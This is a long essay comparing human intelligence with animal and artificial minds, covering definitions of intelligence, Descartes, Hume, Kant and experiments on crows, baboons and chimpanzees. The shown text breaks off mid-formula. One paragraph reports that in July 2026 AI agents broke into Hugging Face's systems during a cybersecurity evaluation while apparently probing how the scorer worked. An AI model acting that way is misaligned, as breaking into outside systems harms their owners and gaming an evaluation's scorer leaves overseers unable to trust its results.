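# Human intelligence compared with animal and artificial minds

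## What do we measure when we compare minds?

Many philosophers since antiquity have held that reason sets humans apart from every other creature. Psychologists began to test that claim on animals in the late nineteenth century, and since the 1950s computer scientists have tried to build machines that think as well as people do. Anyone who compares such different minds needs some account of what intelligence is, but experts have never agreed on one. In 1986, two dozen prominent psychologists each gave a somewhat different definition, as the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

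The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they summarized the common core as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They call anything with this ability an agent, whether it is a person, a dog or a program.

### Skill, learning and test scores

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, because their one-sentence summary does not answer the question. The adult can do far more, but the child may learn new things faster, so the answer depends on whether intelligence means present skill or the ability to learn. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) favors the ability to learn, and points out that people use "gifted" for fast learners rather than for "walking encyclopedias". Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI),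 a loose term for AI with roughly the breadth and level of human mental ability, differ in the same way. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort them into definitions that ask for AI that can already do tasks and definitions that ask for AI that can learn to do them.

In everyday life we use the word "intelligence" for both skill and the ability to learn, because in people skill is usually good evidence of learning. Chollet observes that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the game through some more general ability. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because engineers programmed it to play chess. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent,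 but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Psychologists who study test scores often mean something else by intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different, such as vocabulary and completing visual patterns. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. They use factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for a small number of hidden quantities that would account for these correlations. The broadest is the general factor, or g, which the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed. Some researchers take g to be intelligence itself. Raymond Cattell later divided g into fluid intelligence, a flexible capacity to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up.

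The g factor describes how people differ from one another, so if everyone in a population had the same scores, there would be no correlations and no g, however clever everyone was. An IQ score is also relative, because it places a person within a group whose average the testers set at 100. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. Runners, swimmers and basketball players would probably show correlated results across a set of athletic tests, and a statistician could extract a general fitness factor from them, but that would not mean a very fit person could cope with any physical task, such as one on the surface of Venus.

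Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that such a score does not show general intelligence, because any link between the puzzles and wider ability holds, at best, within one species. They seem clearly right. To find out whether a machine that does well on one test also does well on others, we need to test machines.

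### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent and owe nothing to human test design. They borrowed a set-up from animal training. The agent acts, the environment answers with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is

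Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π stands for the agent, defined by its complete rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. The letter μ stands for an environment, and Σ_μ is the sum over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

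The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), sets how much each environment counts. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence tests already depend on this principle. For example, the accepted answer for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

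The measure has well-known problems, several of which its inventors list. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build. The length of a description also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Favouring simple environments in this way gives any single complex environment, including chess, almost no weight compared with the simplest ones. No one knows where humans would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter question whether a human, whose brain is specialised for human senses, would score much higher than some learning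 algorithms.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet starts from a complaint about how AI researchers measure progress. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a known task, he argues, either by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice data, and neither purchase says anything about how the system would handle a task that no one had prepared it for. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Leaving out some averaging, each task adds to the score in proportion to

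skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of a good solution that the system contains before it starts to learn. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that neither the starting system nor the simplest rule that worked during training would supply. Chollet measures all three as fractions of the length of the shortest adequate solution.

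He illustrates the last of them with points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The very short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both, but it fails when the next point, at −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the new point right.

Suppose a child starts a new board game already knowing a fifth of what good play requires, learns another three tenths from practice, and has to work out the remaining half. The child's fraction is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. A program that starts with the complete solution has priors of 1, no experience and nothing left to generalise, so its fraction is 0 ÷ 1, or zero, however well it plays.

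Chollet ties his measure to a chosen range of tasks, and he recommends the human range because, in his view, human intelligence is broad but specialised. He does not claim to have found the one true definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the approach may in practice measure aptitude for the kind of abstract puzzle Chollet uses as a test. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the sprawling everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet's quantities also depend on the same uncomputable complexity as Legg and Hutter's, and he admits that measuring a system's priors in full would be impractical.

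### One pair, two rankings

A chess engine easily beats a child at chess, but a child who is learning a new board game ranks higher on both formal definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low on their definition because it earns little reward outside chess. On Chollet's definition, a chess engine scores close to zero because its makers supplied its skill.

The definitions give different results if the engine is replaced by a program with a library of ready-made strategies for millions of games and simple tasks, and a routine that recognises which one it is facing. The library includes the child's new board game, so the program plays it well from the first move, while the child loses a few games before getting the idea. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up reward from the first move, regardless of where the competence came from, so a library that covered enough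 of the simplest environments would put the program above the child. The program's score on Chollet's measure would stay near zero.

Legg and Hutter lean towards Chollet's view when they write that being able to deal with a hard problem at once is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. Their formula only partly reflects this. It gives fast learners a higher score than slow ones, since slow learners miss out on reward, but it gives an even higher score to an agent that has no need to learn. That is a reasonable result for measuring what a machine can do on familiar work, but a poor guide to how it will cope with a problem its builders did not foresee.

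### How today's AI systems work

Most current AI systems are neural networks, not hand-written engines or libraries of strategies. A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation to the sum and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this a vast number of times.

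A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce text, it picks a token, adds it to the end and runs again. After this prediction training, developers usually train the model further with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, and a scoring procedure rates them, for example by human preference or by checking whether code runs. These ratings are a practical form of Legg and Hutter's reward signal, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

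Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. A frozen model can still use new information in the text it is given. For example, if that text includes a few rounds of an invented word game, the model may play the next round correctly. It can no longer use this information once the text is gone, unless other software has saved it. Whether this counts as learning depends on how one defines the system's boundary. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which measures learning by the energy it uses, treats a system that has stopped learning as having zero acquisition efficiency at that moment but not zero intelligence. That description of a frozen model seems sensible, and it is a reason to report skill and learning separately.

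Researchers compare AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls what information it receives and keeps, and what actions it can take. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and repeatable, but by themselves they measure only skill at the tasks they contain. If the training data included the questions or similar ones, a high score may reflect little more than recall.

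### Rules for a fair comparison

Performance is what a subject does on a particular occasion, and competence is the underlying ability. Performance can be a misleading guide to competence. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses, so a purely visual test could make them look less intelligent than they are. Experimenters also cannot tell an animal what the task is, so an animal may fail only because it did not discover what they wanted. Success can also be misleading. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but Chollet credits its programmer, who had worked out the method.

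Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the distinction to AI. They expect machines to combine superhuman results with mistakes that few people would make, and they argue that such mistakes do not, on their own, show a lack of general intelligence. Without a limit, this argument would excuse every failure. A tester who blames a bad result on the format of the questions should change the format and see whether the result improves. If it does not, a lack of competence is the better explanation.

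Comparative psychologists have an older rule against the opposite mistake, reading too much into success. Under Morgan's canon, named after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, they should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would account for it. A dog that opens a gate may understand latches, or it may have hit on the right movement by accident and repeated it because the gate opened. Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that the canon requires the least mentalistic interpretation that is still fair to the evidence, and that readers have often mistaken it for a blanket ban on mental explanations.

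Morgan's canon does not stop researchers from overestimating people. Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals against an exaggerated idea of what humans typically do. His remedy comes from David Hume, who held that an explanation of a mental operation found in both people and animals should apply to both. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* extends the charge to neural networks, arguing that critics examine the machine's score closely but hardly examine the supposed human equivalent. Hardly anyone can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head, so a model's mistakes at this task without a calculator are not a good reason to dismiss it.

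Researchers can avoid both errors by testing people as carefully as the animals or machines they are compared with. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use a case study to show how taking humans as the reference point can distort the interpretation of a machine's results. Chollet would compare only systems that can learn the same tasks to the same standard from similar priors, and would then ask which of them needed less experience. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) complain that some published studies don't even report how many people took the test or how expert those people were. They cite as a good example an object recognition study that gave people and machines matching trials.

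## Why has reason been thought to set humans apart?

Philosophers who wanted to set humans apart from other creatures usually appealed to reason rather than intelligence. To reason is to draw a conclusion from information in a way that depends on whether the information supports it. For example, a hunter is reasoning when he sees fresh tracks and concludes that deer are near, but not when he announces this every morning whatever he sees, even on the days when he is right. An animal or machine could therefore do well on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence without reasoning, if instinct or its builders had equipped it well enough. Most of the classic arguments concern what a creature can do at present, though Hume's depends on how it learns.

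### Aristotle's rational soul

In *On the Soul*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle uses the word "soul" for the powers that make a body a living thing. Plants can feed, grow and reproduce. Animals can also perceive and desire, and most can move around. Humans have all these powers and can also think, as could any beings similar or superior to humans, whose existence Aristotle leaves open. The higher powers depend on the lower ones, which he compares to the way a square contains a triangle that drawing a diagonal would make.

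In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle bases his account of the good life on this scheme. He looks for an activity that belongs to humans alone. He sets aside growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share, and is left with a life guided by reason. This argument works only if animals have no reason. He argues that they have none because belief involves conviction, and conviction involves being open to persuasion, which requires *logos*, a Greek word for both speech and reason. Elsewhere he is less strict, reporting that people call some animals prudent because they provide for their own future, and saying that some psychological traits differ between humans and animals only in degree.

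*Reason v. Rule*, an essay in the newsletter Unpopular Front, applies to AI another of Aristotle's distinctions, between technique, which means following set procedures, and practical wisdom, the ability to recognise the right thing to do in a particular case. The essay argues that AI may have technique but cannot have practical wisdom, because that comes only from long experience of particular cases. Aristotle used this point to explain why young people can be good at geometry but not yet wise. The point is less convincing when applied to a language model, because its training text describes more cases than anyone could live through. The essay would need to show that reading about cases is no substitute for dealing with them.

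### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes distinguished humans from animals much more sharply. He thought that mechanical laws explained everything an animal did, and that only an immaterial mind could think. Lee (2026) observes in *The Thinking Machine* that the machine thus became a model of the living body. In Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes accepted that we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey. But he believed that a machine in human shape would always fail two tests.

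The first test is flexible use of language. Descartes argues that a machine could not arrange words in different ways to answer whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. He grants that it could utter words that suit what is happening to it. It might ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out in pain when you touch it in another.

The second test is general competence. Descartes writes that a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act from knowledge. He describes reason as "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He calls it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for practical purposes, for one machine to contain enough arrangements for every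 situation in life. The second test therefore rests on an estimate of what mechanisms can do rather than a proof.

Descartes thought that all animals fail both tests. He observed that parrots and magpies can pronounce words but cannot show that they think what they are saying, while people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. He also argued that outdoing us at a single task does not show that an animal has reason, since a clock keeps time better than we do. Animals still fail the first test. Many signal in ways that fit the situation, but none has held an open-ended conversation, including the apes that learned some signs from human trainers. The second test separates humans from animals less clearly, because some animals solve problems for which they have no ready-made instinct.

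Deep Blue fails both tests, and the program with a library of strategies for millions of games is almost exactly the machine Descartes had in mind. Language models, by contrast, give relevant replies to nearly anything a user types, so they pass the first test as Descartes worded it. He treated such replies as proof of thought because he believed no mechanism could produce them. Now that one does, either the mechanism thinks or such replies do not prove thought. The same choice arises for Alan Turing's better-known conversation test.

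Language models also pass part of the second test. A model uses the same weights to translate a letter, debug a program and plan a holiday, so it does not need a separate arrangement for each task. But it does not act well in "all the occurrences of life". Some of its limits have little to do with reasoning. For example, it cannot calm a frightened horse because it has no body. Others are mistakes on tasks that look easy. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that such errors do not by themselves disprove general intelligence, Descartes moved too quickly from particular failures to a total absence of reason. People also fail in some situations, and he did not conclude that they were machines.

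### Hume and Darwin on animal reason

David Hume could agree that animals lack the kind of reason Descartes described, because he thought that people hardly use it either. In "Of the Reason of Animals", a short section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he considers a dog that hears anger in its master's voice and expects a beating. The dog expects this because an angry tone has so often come with a beating before. It does not perceive any necessary connection between them, and it has no argument that the future will resemble the past.

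Hume had already argued that people learn about causes in the same way. We expect bread to nourish us because it always has. If we try to prove that nature will continue as before, we have to rely on past experience, which assumes the very point in question. Hume also held that an explanation of a mental operation should cover both people and animals, so if custom explains the dog's inference, it explains the same inference in its owner. The dog's expectation also meets the definition of reasoning above, at least in a modest way, since it would fade if angry words stopped leading to blows.

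Hume's account of custom explains only conclusions about matters of fact, not proofs. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had said in his *Monadology* (1714) that people, like animals, rely on memory of what followed what in three quarters of their actions, but that they alone know necessary truths such as those of mathematics. Hume does explain, in a note to his later *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, how people could surpass animals by so much if both learn from custom. He points to differences that also exist among people, in attention and memory, in how long a chain of consequences they can follow, and in how much they learn from others' experience through books and conversation.

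Econlib's *David Hume's Wisdom in the Age of AI* draws a parallel between Hume's view of knowledge and AI systems that learn from data instead of explicit rules. Given this parallel, anyone who accepts Hume's account of everyday inference cannot dismiss a language model merely because it learned patterns from past examples.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argues that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, although great, is "one of degree and not of kind". He says the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet countless intermediate animals fill that first gap. His evidence that animals reason is largely anecdotal. When the naturalist Johann Rengger first gave eggs to monkeys in Paraguay, they smashed them and lost most of the contents. Later they tapped one end gently and picked off the bits of shell.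 Rengger also gave them sugar wrapped in paper, sometimes with a live wasp inside. After a monkey had been stung once, it held each packet to its ear before opening it.

The monkeys clearly learned, but the stories do not show how. A monkey that connects buzzing with pain might behave this way without having worked anything out. Under Morgan's canon, researchers should consider that kind of possibility. Hume would reply that a person who listened to the packet might be doing no more than the monkey.

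### Responding to reasons and reflecting on them

Philosophers who still believe that only humans are rational usually use "rational" in a more demanding sense. The philosopher Giacomo Melis distinguishes the possible meanings in a talk handout, *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?* Some biologists call behaviour rational if it helps an animal survive, and some economists call it rational if it maximises a measurable benefit, as when starlings forage efficiently. Neither definition requires the animal to think about what it is doing. Melis compares the many small bodily adjustments a person makes while catching a ball with the decision to catch it. Only the decision could be rational in the more demanding sense, because the content of the person's thoughts explains it.

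A creature may respond to reasons without reflecting on them. If a dog believes there is food behind a door because it smells food there, and gives up the belief when the smell turns out to come from elsewhere, it has responded to a reason. To be reflectively rational, the dog would have to assess the smell as evidence. Denying that dogs can respond to reasons would mean denying that they act on beliefs and desires at all, and Melis thinks the real dispute is about whether they can reflect on reasons.

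He thinks a reflective creature must be able to pick out its reasons and judge how well they support a belief or action, as adults do when asked "why?". It need not have the concept of a reason, which few people fully command. He sketches an experiment for animals that cannot answer such questions. An animal first comes to prefer a reliable source of information to an unreliable one. The experimenter then presents the unreliable source in a new setting. If the animal hesitates at once, it may have had a thought such as "this source is unreliable", which is about the quality of evidence rather than the location of food.

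A simpler possible explanation is that the animal learned to dislike the source and carried that dislike into the new setting. This would be less plausible if the animal had found out that the source was faulty without ever having lost anything by trusting it. In a paper of the same title, Melis and Susana Monsó focus on evidence that a source is faulty, which philosophers call an undermining defeater. Such evidence shows that the grounds for a belief are poor, without showing that the belief is false.

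Language models answer "why?" questions fluently, but the stated reason may not be what produced the answer. The same is true of people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A good explanation from a person or a model is therefore weak evidence of reflection. A better test is to change the evidence they are given and see whether their conclusion changes in the way the explanation implies.

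### Is reason added to an animal mind?

The account so far suggests that humans have perceptions and desires like those of other animals, plus a separate ability to inspect and correct what these produce. The philosopher Matthew Boyle calls this an additive theory. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016), he argues instead for a transformative theory, in which reason changes what it is to perceive and desire. When a person sees that the milk has boiled over, her seeing it is already something she could cite as a reason, and Boyle thinks an account of human perception should start from this fact.

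He makes two main objections to the additive view, both modelled on old objections to Descartes's separation of mind and body. First, if perceptions and desires have no built-in connection with reason, it is hard to see how they could give a person reasons rather than merely push her one way or another. Second, it is unclear why she should regard the animal whose urges she supervises as herself rather than as a creature in her care.

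Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, describes a reflective person as "backing up" from her desires to consider whether to act on them. Critics say that this puts desires outside reason, where they can have no authority. Pendlebury answers in *Kantians Desire* that a desire can originate outside reason and still count in deliberation because reason gives it that role. If Pendlebury is right, an additive theory may survive Boyle's first objection, at least for desires.

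Perceptual illusions are some evidence that the layers are separate. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we have measured them. A defender of the transformative view can reply that people treat the misleading appearance as something to check, which a non-reflective animal would not. But that is a difference in how people use what they see. Boyle's argument depends on the stronger claim that the seeing itself is different, which the illusion does not settle.

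### Degree or kind?

Descartes says in Part I of the *Discourse* that reason is complete in every person, following the scholastic view that "greater and less" apply only to the incidental features of a species and not to its nature. On this view, an animal either has reason or lacks it, just as a shape either is a triangle or isn't. Darwin's claim that human and animal minds differ in degree requires that reason, or at least the abilities that make it up, come in amounts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one scale could rank all intelligent beings even roughly. If they are right, "more" and "less" have a clear meaning only for a particular ability.

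Even for a single ability, a difference in degree can produce a new kind of result. Suppose each generation of a species passes on a fixed fraction *r* of its skills to the next and invents ten new ones. The stock of skills will settle at 10 ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 20 skills when *r* is 0.5, 100 when it is 0.9, and 1,000 when it is 0.99. If nothing is lost, the stock grows by ten every generation without limit. A small increase in how faithfully the young learn, from 0.99 to 1, therefore removes the limit on how many skills the species can accumulate.

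Darwin doubted that abstract thought and self-consciousness were unique to humans, but suggested that if they were, they might be by-products of other highly developed faculties, and above all of the long use of language. A defender of human uniqueness could accept this origin and still say that these abilities are new in kind. Melis says that if animals can think about the reliability of a source, human and animal rationality may differ only in degree. He adds that this would not show that animals can think about their own beliefs, so someone could still claim a difference in kind there. The two sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to call the difference one of degree or of kind, unless they first say whether they are comparing the mechanism, how much of it each has, or its results.

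### Can reason judge ends?

The views discussed so far treat reason as a way to reach true conclusions or useful actions. Legg and Hutter's measure also takes the reward as given. An agent's score depends on how much reward it collects, not on whether it asks if the reward is worth having. In *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Sasha Mudd objects to this view. She had heard a computer scientist tell an audience that language models optimise and get better at it from past experience, and that this is intelligence.

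Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and Mudd traces to him the view that reason only finds the means to a goal. She sides with Immanuel Kant. In a passage that Science and Culture Today quotes, she explains that, for Kant, a person can also use reason to judge whether the goal is worth any effort, whether it is justified and whether pursuing it treats other people as mere tools. Reath explains in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason* that Kant himself describes humanity more broadly, as the capacity to set oneself any end at all, including ends that morality does not require.

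Mudd says that a mechanical being is driven by its prior states, while a rational being can act for the sake of a future that does not yet exist, such as a repaired friendship or a reformed law. But a chess engine also evaluates positions that have never occurred on any board and selects moves to bring one about, so the ability to represent such a future cannot separate rational beings from mechanical ones. Her argument has to rest on the claim that a rational being originates its own ends, which the engine does not.

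She also cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR reported the next month that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This fits her description of skill serving an unexamined goal, although one incident cannot show that machines are unable to examine goals.

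Humeans answer that people can criticise their ends without any special power of reason. Reason can show a smoker that cigarettes will shorten the life he wants to spend with his children, and his stronger desire then outweighs the weaker one. Hume also thought that people have a moral sense, a disposition to feel approval or disapproval when they consider a character or action from a general point of view. In a commentary on Mudd's essay, Downes (2026) praises her account of the two philosophers but rejects her conclusion, and says she should have discussed the moral sense. The central dispute is whether an argument could give someone a new end without appealing to anything he already cared about. Kantians believe that it could, and Humeans ask for an example that involves no hidden desire.

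If Hume is right, the ability to judge ends depends on what a creature cares about, so it does not set human reason apart. Many animals also care about their young and their companions. On this view, a machine could reason well and still judge ends poorly because it lacked the right concerns. The philosopher Yuk Hui takes the Kantian side. Erasmus University's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* reports his view that a machine cannot by definition have moral autonomy, because it always follows rules that someone else imposed. But people also get their first rules from others, mostly from parents and neighbours. On Kant's account, they become autonomous when they can test those rules and reject the ones that fail. A definition cannot settle whether a machine could do the same.

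## How well do other animals reason, and what do humans add?

Darwin's stories about Rengger's monkeys could not show how the animals had learned, because nobody controlled what they saw, heard or ate. Experimenters now control these, and the better experiments add a condition in which a simpler explanation predicts a different choice. Most tests measure an animal's current skill, often after long training, though some also count the attempts it needed to learn.

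### Matching one relation to another

Relational reasoning is reasoning about how things are related (same, different, larger) rather than about the things themselves. Comparative psychologists usually test it with a task called relational matching-to-sample. The animal sees a sample pair of identical shapes, such as two circles, and then chooses between two new pairs, such as two triangles or a square and a cross. The triangles are correct because they match each other, as the circles do. If the sample had been two different shapes, the square and cross would have been correct. No shape in the correct pair looks like a shape in the sample, so the animal can't succeed by picking whatever looks most like the sample. It has to compare one relation with another, as people do when they complete an analogy.

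In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues gave the test to two hooded crows that had never practised it. They had first taught the crows identity matching, in which the correct card shows the same colour, shape or number of items as the sample. In each trial the experimenter slid a tray into the cage with the sample card in the middle and a covered cup on either side, and the crow uncovered one. A screen hid the crow and the experimenter from each other, so the crow could not pick up accidental hints. Three quarters of the trials were identity problems with pairs of items, and only a correct choice earned mealworms. In the remaining trials the crow could match only by relation, and both cups held mealworms so that the rewards could not teach it the rule.

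In their first sessions with size, shape and colour, the crows chose the relational match on 56 of 72 such trials, when guessing would have given about 36. Their scores did not improve over eight sessions with each kind of item, further evidence that they weren't learning the rule during the test. Across all sessions, one bird averaged 69% and the other 75%. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues later found in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that amazon parrots could also match relations without training on the task. Smirnova and colleagues think that identity training gave their crows a broad idea of sameness, which the birds then extended to pairs. They do not claim that crows solve the task the way people do.

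Monkeys find analogy problems harder. Some of the apes that had solved them earlier had language training, and Medical Xpress (2011) quotes the psychologist Joël Fagot on the long debate over whether the ability depends on language. Fagot and Thompson (2011) therefore tested 29 baboons in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems*. After a baboon touched a pair of shapes on a screen, two new pairs replaced it, and the baboon had to touch the pair whose shapes were related in the same way. Only 6 of the 29 learned to do this, but 5 of those 6 could then do it with new shapes. The six successes show that an animal can learn the task without language, though the 23 failures suggest that baboons do not ordinarily think this way.

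The successes could have a simpler explanation. A pair of identical shapes looks uniform and a pair of different ones looks varied, so an animal could match uniform to uniform and varied to varied without any idea of "same" or "different". Fagot, Wasserman and Young, in *Discriminating the relation between relations*, taught two baboons the task with displays of 16 pictures and concluded that entropy, a measure of variety, played a key role in the baboons' performance. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits, and sixteen different ones have log₂ 16, or 4 bits. With pairs, the difference is only 1 bit, so variety is a weaker but still usable cue.

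Researchers can test whether an animal is judging by category (same or different) or by the amount of variety by using a display in which nearly all the items match. Such a display has little variety, but its items are not all the same. *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations* compares baboons and people on a task that either strategy could solve and concludes that both species judged by category. Nobody has ruled out that the two crows relied on variety. Even so, variety is a property of a whole pair, so a crow that had learned only to match single items would have had to notice it unprompted.

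### Changing a belief when its support fails

Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó suggested that an animal might be judging its own reasons when it responds to evidence that a source is faulty. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested how chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda respond to conflicting evidence, including evidence of this kind. They hid food in one of several boxes and gave the animals clues. The chimpanzees trusted the sight of food most, then the sound of food in a shaken box, and traces of food least, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice*.

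In two of the experiments, the experimenter gave a chimpanzee a clue that favoured one box and let it choose, then gave it a clue for the other box and let it choose again. The chimpanzees switched more often when the first clue had been the weaker one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that 15 chimpanzees took part and that so large a difference would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Jan Engelmann, who helped run the study, told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that many other animals would probably pass this test, because they would only need to follow whichever kind of clue had more often led to food.

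The next experiments were harder to pass that way. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes one in which chimpanzees got a strong clue about one box, a weak clue about another and no clue about a third. When the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, they mostly chose the one with the weak clue, so they had remembered it even while preferring the other box. In another experiment, they either heard the same box shaken twice, or heard it shaken once and then saw a second piece of food drop in. They changed their choice more readily for the new information than for the repeated rattle, which suggests they weren't merely counting clues.

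The experiment that surprised Engelmann most tested whether chimpanzees notice when a clue is no longer good evidence. After an animal chose a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which could explain the rattle, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the animal saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a fully transparent screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes more often after seeing the stone or the picture than after seeing the leaf or the transparent screen. If they had only lost interest in a box once something inedible came out of it, the leaf should have had the same effect as the stone.

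Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence in a reflective process. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann says the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. But an animal could behave this way by thinking only about boxes, stones and food. Suppose that food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, that one of them has a one-in-four chance of containing a stone, and that either object would make it rattle. A rattle raises the probability of food in that box from 50% to 80%. When the stone comes out, it explains the rattle, and the probability falls back to 50%. Even a faint clue that the food is in the other box should then make that box the better choice. A chimpanzee that does something like this is reasoning, but not necessarily about its own beliefs. Melis's proposed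 experiment with an unreliable source would test more directly whether chimpanzees think about their own beliefs.

Two other studies examine whether apes know when they might be wrong. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered to swap it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted the swap more often when they had not seen where the food went. They also adjusted their decisions when they learned what was in the other cup, which is a simple case of "A or B; not A; therefore B". An animal could pick the right cup just by avoiding an empty one, but it would need more than that habit to judge how much to risk on the remaining cup. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that when old and new evidence conflict but are equally strong,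 apes and young children look again, starting with the place they first believed was correct.

The 2026 abstract adds a social experiment in which a chimpanzee chose a box and then watched a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had looked inside, but not what was there. Chimpanzees gave up their own choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

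### Planning or habit?

Apes and ravens will choose a tool they cannot use until hours later. In an experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, orangutans and bonobos first learned to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects. The ape then left the room for an hour, or overnight in one condition. If it had taken the tool, it could use it when it returned. The apes chose the right tool more often than expected by chance. Ravens did much the same in a study by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, sometimes passing up a small piece of food for a tool that would later get them better food.

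It is natural to say that these animals pictured the future and prepared for it. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, asked whether a much simpler process could produce the same choices. Associative learning strengthens links between events according to what follows them. Lind's model keeps a value *v* for doing something in response to a given object, and a value *w* for the object itself. After each step it updates both:

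Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

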